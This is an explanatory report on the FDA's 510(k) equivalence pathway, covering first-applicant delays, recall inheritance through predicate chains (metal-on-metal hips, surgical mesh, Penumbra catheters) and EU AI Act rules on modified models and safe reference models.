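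Stern's other explanation is that neither the maker nor the FDA knows what a first application should contain. After the agency published guidance for stents, heart valves and some other heart devices, review times fell by 6.1 months in the most cautious estimate. Only 15 applications in the sample came after the guidance, and the FDA may have written it for devices it was already learning to review faster. Still, if the result holds, the agency can remove much of the extra delay for first applicants without asking for less evidence of safety.

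A 7.2-month delay is expensive for a company whose product has only a few years before competitors arrive. Stern estimates the cost of the capital tied up during the delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies should find this harder to bear. Among cardiovascular devices, financially constrained firms accounted for 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on how Stern defined them. The difference was statistically weak, reaching significance at the 10% level under two of the three definitions.

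These results bear only indirectly on 510(k), because followers in Stern's sample still had to prove their devices safe and effective with their own evidence. When the pioneer goes through De Novo and the follower through 510(k), the follower usually needs less evidence and gets a faster decision, so the disadvantage of being first is probably larger than in Stern's sample.

### What the extra testing buys

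Until recently, Europe and the United States applied very different standards to the same high-risk devices. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2018) studied one such device between 2004 and 2013, the coronary stent, a mesh tube that holds a heart artery open. The EU required evidence of safety and basic performance, while the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, usually from large randomized trials.

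On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but these accounted for only 23% of European use. The rest reached the United States an average of ten months after their European launch. American doctors had better evidence, however. Makers had published trials of 86% of stents before their US launch but of only 20% before their European launch, and the median number of trial patients was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe.

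European hospitals seem to have valued this evidence. While a stent already on sale in Europe was going through US trials, they gradually used more of it, and its market share became steadier. Stents without US trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town infer that European doctors were learning from trials that US rules required.

They then estimated how long trials should last. In simplified form, their model treats a doctor's uncertainty about a new stent as

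1 / (knowledge at European launch + knowledge gained per month × extra months of trials)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge at launch is 1, each month of trials adds 0.1, and uncertainty is the inverse of knowledge. Uncertainty then falls from 1 to 0.5 after ten months and to 0.33 after twenty. The first ten months remove half of the original uncertainty, and the next ten remove only a sixth. Each extra month also keeps patients waiting and costs the maker an assumed $1.6 million, so at some point another month of testing is no longer worthwhile.

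In Grennan and Town's model, the best policy for stents requires 16 or 17 months of trials beyond the European requirement. Actual US policy was statistically indistinguishable from this, while European rules were too lax. In the model, the first stents to drop out as testing requirements rise are of below-average quality, so the smaller American selection was less of a loss than a count of the available stents would imply.

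Novelty can make a stent's quality harder to predict, which makes testing more valuable. In Grennan and Town's model, doubling that uncertainty more than doubled the benefit to patients and hospitals from the best testing policy, and halving it left almost no case for going beyond the European requirement. But a novel product may also be the first good treatment for a condition, in which case delay harms patients more. Removing all the older stents from the model reduced the best trial length to seven or eight extra months. A regulator that demands more evidence for every unfamiliar design would account for the uncertainty but ignore the lack of alternatives.

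Grennan and Town take as given the stents that companies developed. They acknowledge that they do not measure how testing rules affect earlier research, when companies choose which designs to pursue.

### Old risks and new risks

Peter Huber, an American lawyer and engineer, objected more broadly to how regulators treat novelty. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, he argued that federal health and safety regulation has two goals that often conflict. Agencies try to reduce old risks, such as those of driving or coal mining, and to keep out new ones, such as those of nuclear power or artificial food additives. Huber thought the result was a major obstacle to innovation and often made the original hazards worse.

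Huber's argument depends on a claim he makes in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, that new technologies are on average safer than the ones they displace but face much closer scrutiny. Suppose an old device injures 10 in every 1,000 patients each year and its replacement would injure 6. Each year of review then leads to four more injuries per 1,000 patients. If the replacement would injure 15, each year it stays off the market prevents five. A reviewer does not know in advance whether a particular device is safer than the old one, and Huber's average cannot settle that. It does show that a regulator should compare a new product with whatever people will use in the meantime.

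The 1976 device law only partly fits Huber's description, because the 510(k) pathway extended the easier treatment of existing devices to new products that resembled them. The law therefore favored familiar designs more than it favored old products.

The US Clean Air Act distinguished more sharply between old and new. New plants had to meet strict federal emission standards that did not apply to most existing plants unless their owners made major modifications. A power company with an old coal-fired boiler could avoid paying for modern pollution controls by keeping the boiler running. In *The Market for Risk*, Huber complained that a company that built a plant cleaner than the law required could not take over another polluter's duty to cut emissions, so it had less to gain from the cleaner design.

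Economists have generally found that stricter rules for new pollution sources discouraged companies from replacing or upgrading old plants, though the effect on total pollution is less clear. This supports Huber's view that exempting old products can delay better ones, but the comparison with 510(k) is imperfect. A major upgrade to an old power plant could bring it under the strict standards, which gave its owner a reason to stick to routine maintenance. A device maker, by contrast, can usually make a substantial upgrade through another 510(k), so the device rules favor replacing an old product with a similar one.

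### The case for 510(k)

Devices that follow the first of their kind are useful to patients and hospitals. Under premarket approval, the first device in one of Stern's product codes was the only one on the market for an average of 3.8 years. A cheaper route for similar products can shorten that period, and Rogers's results suggest that many of the companies using it will be new to the business.

Lower prices are a plausible benefit, but the evidence for them is weaker. Rogers found no clear change in the price of medical procedures after devices moved into 510(k), though only three device types had usable price data. Prices did fall after devices moved from 510(k) into class I. Rogers reports a 32% drop, but the estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 27%. Competition appears to have reduced prices most where makers no longer needed clearance.

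Small steps can also add up to a large improvement. Suppose the X-ray triage program from the previous section misses 10% of collapsed lungs, and each of ten successive versions cuts the misses by a tenth. The last version would miss about 3.5%. Hospitals would get each version as it was finished, and users could report problems along the way. The equivalence test does not require improvement, so the pressure to improve has to come from customers and competitors.

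Daily-wear contact lenses are an example of gains from improving a familiar product. The FDA made these lenses easier to develop by moving them to class II, and Rogers credits that change with helping to bring about a breakthrough patent worth an estimated $930 million and the rise of the Acuvue brand.

However, the sooner competitors cite a De Novo device as their predicate, the less time its maker has to recover the higher cost of going first. Cheap entry for followers, the feature of 510(k) that most helps competition, may therefore reduce the reward for creating a device category, even if the FDA reviews every novel device promptly.

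### Devices that nobody built

The FDA's clearance counts can't show how many novel devices the pathway has deterred, because they omit devices that makers abandoned. For example, engineers in one country might propose 3,000 modest updates and 100 novel devices, then abandon 60 of the novel ones because of the burden of review. Engineers in another country with the same review system might propose 3,000 updates and only 40 novel devices, all of which reach the market. Both regulators would record 3,000 clearances and 40 novel devices, even though review deterred novel devices only in the first country.

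Clearances are also a poor measure of how novel the cleared devices are. Siemens got CT software that uses deep learning cleared through 510(k), so some cleared devices do contain new technology. Others may have been more ambitious until their makers removed a function that no predicate had. The FDA counts these as ordinary clearances, and the removed function isn't recorded.

The Mercatus Center's *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl* treats this invisible loss as the real harm of regulation and says "we will never know" which valuable technologies inventors left on scratch pads. That describes the problem fairly, but it gives no reason to think that many valuable technologies were lost. The abandoned ideas would be just as unknown if companies had dropped mostly bad ones, or had dropped good ones for lack of money or customers.

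Researchers can recover part of the missing record. Patents reveal some ideas before companies submit a product, so Rogers's patent results are more informative than the submission counts. European sales reveal devices that never reached the United States, but only those that someone thought worth developing for Europe. The FDA also knows which makers received permission to test a device in patients but never applied to sell it. Stern requested those records, which were not public, but even they would omit any design that a company abandoned before its first trial. Economists studying air pollution have an easier task because they can count the old boilers that companies keep running.

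Research on Europe's newer device rules has run into the same difficulty. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that slower review under those rules reduces innovation rested until recently on companies' own accounts. In a 2026 economic model, slower review discourages innovation because a patent's term starts when the inventor files, so a longer review leaves less time to sell the product under protection. Under the model's assumptions, up to three years of additional protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%, but nobody has yet observed such an increase.

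For 510(k), a closer test may be possible because makers could file De Novo requests directly from 2012. If the lack of a predicate held back novel moderate-risk devices, patents and first-of-a-kind products should have grown faster after 2012 in fields with few suitable predicates than in fields with many.

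## How recalls and design flaws spread through chains of equivalence

Through cumulative drift, a device can end up far worse than its oldest ancestor even if each version is only slightly worse than the one before it. Suppose the X-ray triage program from the earlier examples misses 10% of collapsed lungs, and reviewers accept any version that misses up to 2 percentage points more than its predecessor. The first update could miss 12%, the second 14%, and the tenth 30%. If reviewers instead compared every version with the original, using the same 2-point tolerance, they would reject the version that missed 14%.

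The equivalence test allows no such tolerance, but in practice the margin of error in a performance test works like one. Suppose the maker tests each version on a fresh set of 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs. A program with a true miss rate of 10% will miss about 30, and one with a true rate of 12% will miss about 36. Two such tests often differ by seven or eight misses through chance alone, so reviewers could not tell that the new version was worse. They would almost certainly notice the difference if they compared the original with the tenth version, which would miss about 90.

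Drift toward danger also requires something that pushes the changes in one direction, such as a maker that keeps trading a little accuracy for speed. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the miss rate by 2 points, ten changes would typically move it by about 6 points, up or down.

Successors can also inherit a flaw that doesn't grow. Suppose the original program fails on X-rays of children because its maker never tested it on them, and all ten successors fail in the same way. Every version performs exactly as well as the original, so comparing each one with a fixed baseline would not expose the flaw. Someone would have to run a test that was never run on the original, or notice the missed diagnoses in hospitals.

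### The DePuy ASR hip

Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a plastic-lined cup. In a metal-on-metal hip, both parts are metal, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. Congress intended high-risk devices like these to go through premarket approval, but it allowed older types to go through 510(k) until the FDA issued rules for them. In December 2012, 19 high-risk types still fell under that exception.

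The FDA cleared one of these hips, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The table shows the last three links. The information on the first ASR cup comes from DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005), and the information on the other two comes from FDA records that Innolitics has republished.

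| Cleared | Device | Predicates DePuy named |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | ASR modular cup | Pinnacle metal-on-metal cup; Wright Medical's Transcend metal hip; Ultima unipolar heads and sleeves |
| January 2008 | ASR 300 cup | ASR modular cup; Pinnacle cup; a Lunceford cup submitted in 1982 |
| July 2008 | ASR XL | Both earlier ASR cups; Transcend in larger sizes; Ultima heads and sleeves; an ASR sleeve adapter; two hip stems |

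Surgeons use unipolar heads like the Ultima when they replace only the ball of the hip, so the new ball moves against the patient's own socket. The Ultima could therefore serve as a precedent for a large metal ball, but not for one that rubs against a metal cup.

According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the clearance relied on the implant's similarity to its predicates in surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size, though its heads were somewhat larger. Each of these features had appeared in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. The FDA's rule against taking the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another did not prevent this, because DePuy was combining technical features of hip devices.

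The chain began with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

The ASR XL had the same problem. In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010. One Finnish hospital put ASR hips into 887 patients between 2004 and 2009 and had operated again on 316 of them by September 2016, according to *Host-specific factors affect the pathogenesis of adverse reaction to metal debris*.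 Some of those operations followed a rise in blood metal levels that doctors would not have found without close monitoring.

The ASR hip seems to combine inheritance and drift. It inherited its metal-on-metal joint from hips that had already failed, but differed from them in its larger heads and new combination of parts. A fixed baseline would have helped little if it had been the McKee-Farrar. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the Australian registry showed a difference from conventional hips after nine months. At the five-year rates, a trial with 250 patients in each group would have recorded about 33 repeat operations with the ASR and about 8 with other hips.

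### From hernia mesh to transvaginal mesh

Surgical mesh is a fabric that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976, and one of these, Ethicon's Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data supporting the clearance of any of them.

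Transvaginal mesh, which surgeons implant through the vagina, came out of this network along two lines. One led to slings for urinary incontinence:

1. In 1996 the FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling, a polyester mesh coated with collagen, by comparison with existing surgical meshes. It appears to be the product that Zargar and Carr list as "Surgical Fabrics," with 103 descendants.
2. In January 1998 the agency cleared Ethicon's TVT, a narrow polypropylene tape, with ProteGen as a predicate.
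3. In January 1999 Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen because the sling was eroding through patients' tissue. TVT stayed on the market and became a predicate for many later slings.

The other line led to meshes for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder sag into the vagina:

1. Ethicon was selling Prolene, a polypropylene mesh for hernias, before 1976. The FDA cleared a modified version in 1996 and a softer one, Prolene Soft, in 2000.
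2. In 2002 the agency cleared Gynemesh PS, essentially the Prolene Soft material for use in prolapse.
3. In 2005 Ethicon began selling Prolift, a kit of precut Gynemesh with instruments for placing it. The company had decided that Gynemesh's clearance covered the kit. The FDA disagreed when it learned of Prolift two years later, but cleared it in 2008.

In the chain of equivalence from hernia mesh to prolapse mesh, the material changed much less than its surroundings in the body. Hernia mesh lies in the abdominal wall, while transvaginal mesh lies behind thin, flexible tissue, and the surgeon has to insert it through an area full of bacteria. In 2011 the FDA warned that serious complications of prolapse mesh were not rare. It moved these meshes to class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the last two makers to stop selling them because they had not shown that the products were reasonably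 safe and effective.

The TVT sling's predicate failed, but TVT used a different material and surgeons placed it differently. Later trials supported slings of this kind, and they remain on sale, although some patients suffered serious complications. A recalled ancestor is therefore a reason to check a device for the same flaw, but it does not prove that the device has it.

The same caution applies to one of Zargar and Carr's main results, that 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that makers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. One of these, the Composix Kugel, had a plastic ring that could break and injure the bowel. A descendant without a ring could not have that flaw. Zargar and Carr did not check which descendants had copied the faulty parts, and they acknowledge that the extent of inheritance is hard to measure.

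By the time a mesh's flaws came to light, other makers had often copied its design. New meshes typically cited predicates that were only about 4.5 years old, and the three faulty meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls. Those three had 24, 13 and 10 descendants.

### Small changes with large effects

Penumbra makes catheters that suck blood clots out of arteries in the brain. The FDA cleared the first Penumbra system in 2007, using an older clot-removal device, the Merci Retriever, as the predicate. The main evidence was a study of 125 patients with no comparison group. Over the following decade, the agency cleared 12 more Penumbra devices on the basis of earlier ones, and only one of the 12 had new clinical data, according to Schneider (2021) in *Experts*.

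One product in this family, the JET 7 with a more flexible tip, reached the market in 2019 based on a literature review and existing animal data. The new tip had looked harmless in laboratory tests, but it could swell or burst when doctors injected dye through the catheter. Penumbra recalled the product in December 2020, after more than 200 reports of problems, including 14 deaths. By then, most of the clinical evidence for the product family came from devices that differed from the one in use. Krumholz and colleagues, whose analysis Schneider summarizes, call this pattern "device creep," in which supposedly small design changes meaningfully alter how a device works.

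The Boeing 737 MAX is a similar case from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft did not know of the increase. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

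The parallel holds for how reviewers handled changes, concentrating on what was new without fully examining how it would interact with the rest of the aircraft and with its pilots. An international panel of aviation authorities later recommended that regulators assess each change in the context of the whole aircraft. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the changes as minor, because it had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training.

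The parallel also fails in other ways. An aircraft must meet set safety standards, not just resemble an approved aircraft, and the MAX did not inherit MCAS from older 737s. However, an amended certificate lets a maker keep some older features under older standards, which is how the MAX kept a cockpit alerting system that would not have met the rules for an entirely new type.

### How often recalls run in families

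Cases like these attract attention because they went badly. Researchers have to compare many devices, including ones that caused no trouble, to find out whether devices cleared as equivalent to recalled ones are generally more likely to be recalled themselves.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for defects likely to cause serious injury or death, and is unrelated to class I in the device risk system. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

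The 44.1% figure comes from a sample of only recalled devices, so it cannot show that recalled predicates are dangerous. Kadakia and colleagues tested this by comparing devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.40 times as likely to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

Even so, most devices with a recalled predicate probably never have a Class I recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a 510(k) device has about a 0.9% chance of one within nine years of clearance. If the controls had that risk, a risk 6.4 times as high would be just under 6%.

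Herper (2023) reports in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* that the FDA responded to the study by comparing fewer than 150 recalls over five years with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway. This comparison makes recalls look rarer than they are, because at about 3,000 clearances a year, 120,000 devices is about 40 years of clearances, many for products no longer in use. It also does not address whether devices with recalled predicates are riskier than others.

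A ban on citing recalled predicates would have prevented only some of these clearances. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases, neither the maker nor the reviewers could have known about the recall. The FDA could catch more inherited flaws by checking a device's descendants whenever that device is recalled.

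Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied a much larger group of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. They used a text-extraction program to find the predicates in public documents, and estimated how features of those predicates were related to the probability of a Class I or Class II (moderate-risk) recall by the end of 2020. Makers recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%.

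| Feature of the cited predicates | Difference in recall probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.31 points | 2.84 to 15.77 |
| More predicates (one standard deviation) | +1.25 points | 0.62 to 1.87 |
| Older newest predicate (one standard deviation) | −0.78 points | −1.29 to −0.30 |

Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a roughly one in five chance of being recalled, rather than about one in nine. But only 0.8% of the devices, around 280, cited such predicates, and nearly 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. Avoiding the predicates with the most recalls would therefore have little effect on the total number of recalls.

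The results for age and number of predicates are smaller but fit the hip and mesh cases. Everhart's University of Minnesota paper, *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, suggests an explanation for each. The average device's newest predicate was 3.6 years old, which may be too young for its problems to have surfaced. A device with several predicates may also combine their features in a way nobody has tried. If these explanations are right, copying a long-established device is safer than copying the latest one, even though the latest is likely to be more similar.

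### Whether the predicate is to blame

Devices with recalled predicates could be recalled more often than others even if no flaw passed from one device to another. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 devices are infusion pumps with a 20% risk of a serious recall, and the other 9,500 are simpler products with a 1% risk. Each device cites one predicate of its own type, and one device's recall doesn't affect another's. On average, 100 pumps and 95 simpler devices will have recalled predicates. Makers will recall about 21 of these 195 devices, or 10.7%, and about 174 of the 9,805 devices whose predicates were not recalled, or 1.8%. The risk in the first group is about six times that in the second.

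Recall rates vary by device type. Dubin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 16.1% of radiology devices but only 2.6% of physical medicine devices. The matched controls in Kadakia's study should remove some of this distortion, to the extent that the paired devices had similar underlying risks. Matching for the quality of a company's factories would be harder. Makers often cite their own earlier products as predicates, so a careless maker may have to recall both the predicate and its successor for unrelated faults. If both devices use a defective component from the same supplier, discovering the defect could also lead to both recalls.

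Many recalls have little to do with design. Of 2,118 hip devices that the FDA authorized between 1976 and 2020, makers recalled 246, but only 34 for reasons related to the implant's design. A contaminated batch or a wrong label does not carry over to a competitor's device that cites the recalled one.

Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised other objections in an interview with Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*. He said companies usually fix the problem behind a recall, so the device may be a sound predicate again. He added that some recalls result from a change made after clearance, and that a recall can be a correction to a device that stays in use. These are good reasons not to disqualify a predicate forever, but they are less reassuring when the recall came after the next device was cleared, because the newer device may have copied the design before anyone fixed it.

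AI devices show a similar pattern. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He et al., 2026) used a language model to extract information from FDA documents on 1,247 of them. At any given time, devices whose main predicate had a history of recalls were 6.49 times as likely as others to receive their first report of a malfunction or injury. Devices with clinical testing were less than half as likely to receive one as those without. Changes to software or algorithms had no clear association with reports overall. They were associated with reports of hardware faults but not software faults, the reverse of what one would expect if new algorithms were causing the problems. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. Widely used devices generate more reports whatever their quality, and the language model's extractions were often only about 80% accurate.

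The evidence supports treating a recalled predicate as a warning sign, but it does not show how much of the added risk is inherited. A better test would take devices that cite the same recalled predicate and compare those that copied the faulty part with those that did not. If inheritance is the main cause, the devices that copied the part should be recalled much more often.

### Recalls after fuller review

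Serious recalls are common even among devices that passed premarket approval, which suggests that weak review is not the main reason for recalls. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) studied 193 such devices, approved by the FDA between 2014 and 2023, in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had been subject to a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) to a Class I recall, as Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

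The researchers traced 71.7% of the recalls to causes that existed before the devices went on sale, most often the design. The trials may have been too short to reveal these problems, because patients' median follow-up was six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Rita Redberg, the senior author of the hip study, told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval does not guarantee a randomized trial.

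About 30% of the 193 devices were the first of their kind. Craven reports that recalls were significantly associated with a few characteristics, such as supporting or sustaining life, but novelty is not among them. With fewer than 60 first-of-a-kind devices, the study could have missed a moderate difference in recalls.

Dubin and colleagues found in a 2021 study that, at any given time, devices with premarket approval were 7.3 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have their first Class I recall. Devices that need premarket approval are more likely to kill when they fail, and the FDA monitors them more closely after release, so the higher recall rate does not mean that fuller review makes devices more dangerous.

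The FDA's record-keeping also widens the gap. If a maker modifies a 510(k) device enough to need a new clearance, the result counts as a new device. Changes to a device with premarket approval usually go through a supplement, and any later recall goes on the original device's record, so one approval can collect the recalls of many versions.

These supplements let changes accumulate even after a full review. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023), Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues followed 373 approved devices with 10,776 supplements. About two-thirds of the supplements changed manufacturing, and 15% changed the design or components, an average of more than four such changes per device. Only 1.2% belonged to the one category that requires clinical data.

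Two wires that connect defibrillators to the heart, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata, reached patients through supplements to the approvals of products from the mid-1990s. Hundreds of thousands of people received the wires before the makers recalled them, in 2007 and 2011 respectively. Investigators linked failures of the wires to several deaths.

Across all 373 devices, each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of a recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall. The supplements may not have caused all of the added risk. Makers have more reason to modify a popular device, and doctors have more chances to discover its faults. Some supplements may also have been attempts to fix problems that later led to a recall. The FDA's public records rarely show which modification, if any, introduced the fault.

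## The European Union's lighter review for AI models similar to a reviewed model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer assesses its own AI model instead of seeking approval before release, and the European Commission can check the assessment. The developer still needs to know whether a changed model counts as a new one and how much of an earlier assessment it can rely on.

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to models with "systemic risk," such as the risk of helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing work, or compute. Developers of these models can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose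 AI Models*, which appeared on July 10, 2025, and whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing the Code is voluntary. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### What counts as one model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the same developer does to the model afterward, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle. The Commission chose a broad definition because developers merge, compress and retrain models so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The guidelines are not binding,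 and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A model counts as new if its developer trains it from scratch, regardless of its version number or architecture. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, a developer's further work on its own model never produces a new one. GPT-5.5 would be a new model because OpenAI fully retrained the base model. If a company converted its own pre-trained Transformer into a hybrid state-space model, the result would apparently still be the old model, but training the same hybrid from random values would produce a new one.

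This gives developers some reason to keep training an old model. For example, they do not have to notify the Commission of it again. The clearest advantage, though temporary, is a later deadline for complying with the Act. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout their lifecycle, including after further training. If a developer released a model in June 2025 and a further-trained version in October 2026, the later version would keep the 2027 deadline. If the developer instead pre-trained a new design and released it in October 2026, the Act's duties would apply immediately.

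For a developer just below the systemic-risk threshold, the definition can instead disadvantage updates, because compute adds up over a model's life. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and four later rounds of 6 × 10²³ each reaches 1.04 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold. Two separate models of 8 × 10²⁴ each would both stay below it. Starting the second model from the first one's parameters would not avoid the threshold, since the Commission counts the compute that went into reused parameters.

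Neither incentive is likely to be decisive for many projects. Post-training usually needs far less data than pre-training, so developers have a strong financial reason to keep improving an existing model regardless of the law. A developer that follows the Code may also have to reassess an existing model after a material change.

### The one-third test for outside modifiers

When an outside company modifies a model, the Commission considers whether the change is significant enough to make that company the "provider," the party with the legal duties. Its main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as went into the original.

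Few companies that modify a model come close to the compute threshold for becoming providers themselves. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17.3 trillion tokens across pre-training, an intermediate stage and supervised post-training. If every token takes the same compute, an outside company would have to train it on more than about 5.8 trillion further tokens to exceed the threshold. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records would use a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances."

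A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also meet all the duties for such models, including risk assessment.

The European Commission reasons that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so it presumably expects the developer to foresee the effects of smaller ones. Those effects can be hard to foresee, because compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior changes. In the pneumothorax experiment, a small fine-tune made a model much worse on images from its original hospital. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

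Some companies don't know how much compute the original model took to train, because its developer keeps the figure secret. They must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold as their limit, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that knew this could use 30 times as much compute to modify it before becoming a provider.

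The guidelines also do not specify whether a company that modifies a model must count the compute used by earlier modifiers. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original's training compute, none exceeds the threshold alone, although together they use 90%.

### Changes to high-risk systems

The Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, separately from the models inside them. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk system. The provider of such a system must assess it against the Act's requirements before sale and again after a "substantial modification." *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

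A provider of CV-sorting software could therefore describe monthly retraining in its first assessment, set limits on accuracy and bias, and release versions within those limits without a new assessment. It would probably need a new assessment if it adapted the software to choose which employees to dismiss. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, which also do little for novel designs. Ferrario and Hatherley add that a permitted change can still alter outputs that users have learned to rely on.

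These rules do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed them to December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

#### Choosing a technique to stay under the line

A company that uses a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) argues that, to avoid these duties, such a company might steer the model with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, even if both had the same effect. The law would then favor techniques that look like small changes, however much they alter the system's behavior. The company could save a considerable amount, since one estimate cited in the paper puts the cost of compliance for some systems and models at up to €400,000.

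Yew and colleagues draw their evidence from other industries. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. They acknowledge that there is little documentation of such behavior under the AI Act so far. There could hardly be any for high-risk systems, because the duties companies would be avoiding have not taken effect.

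For general-purpose models, the researchers point to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model may perform nearly as well while staying below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's guidelines partly prevent this, because the developer must count the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model, but not the compute used to train the larger model itself.

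### Safe reference models

The closest EU counterpart to 510(k) is Appendix 2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It lets a developer that has signed the Code give a model a lighter review if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for lighter review on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

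The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code appeared, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. The developer making the comparison has enough information about the model's architecture, capabilities, behavior and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
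3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
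3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behavior or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to believe the risk is materially higher.

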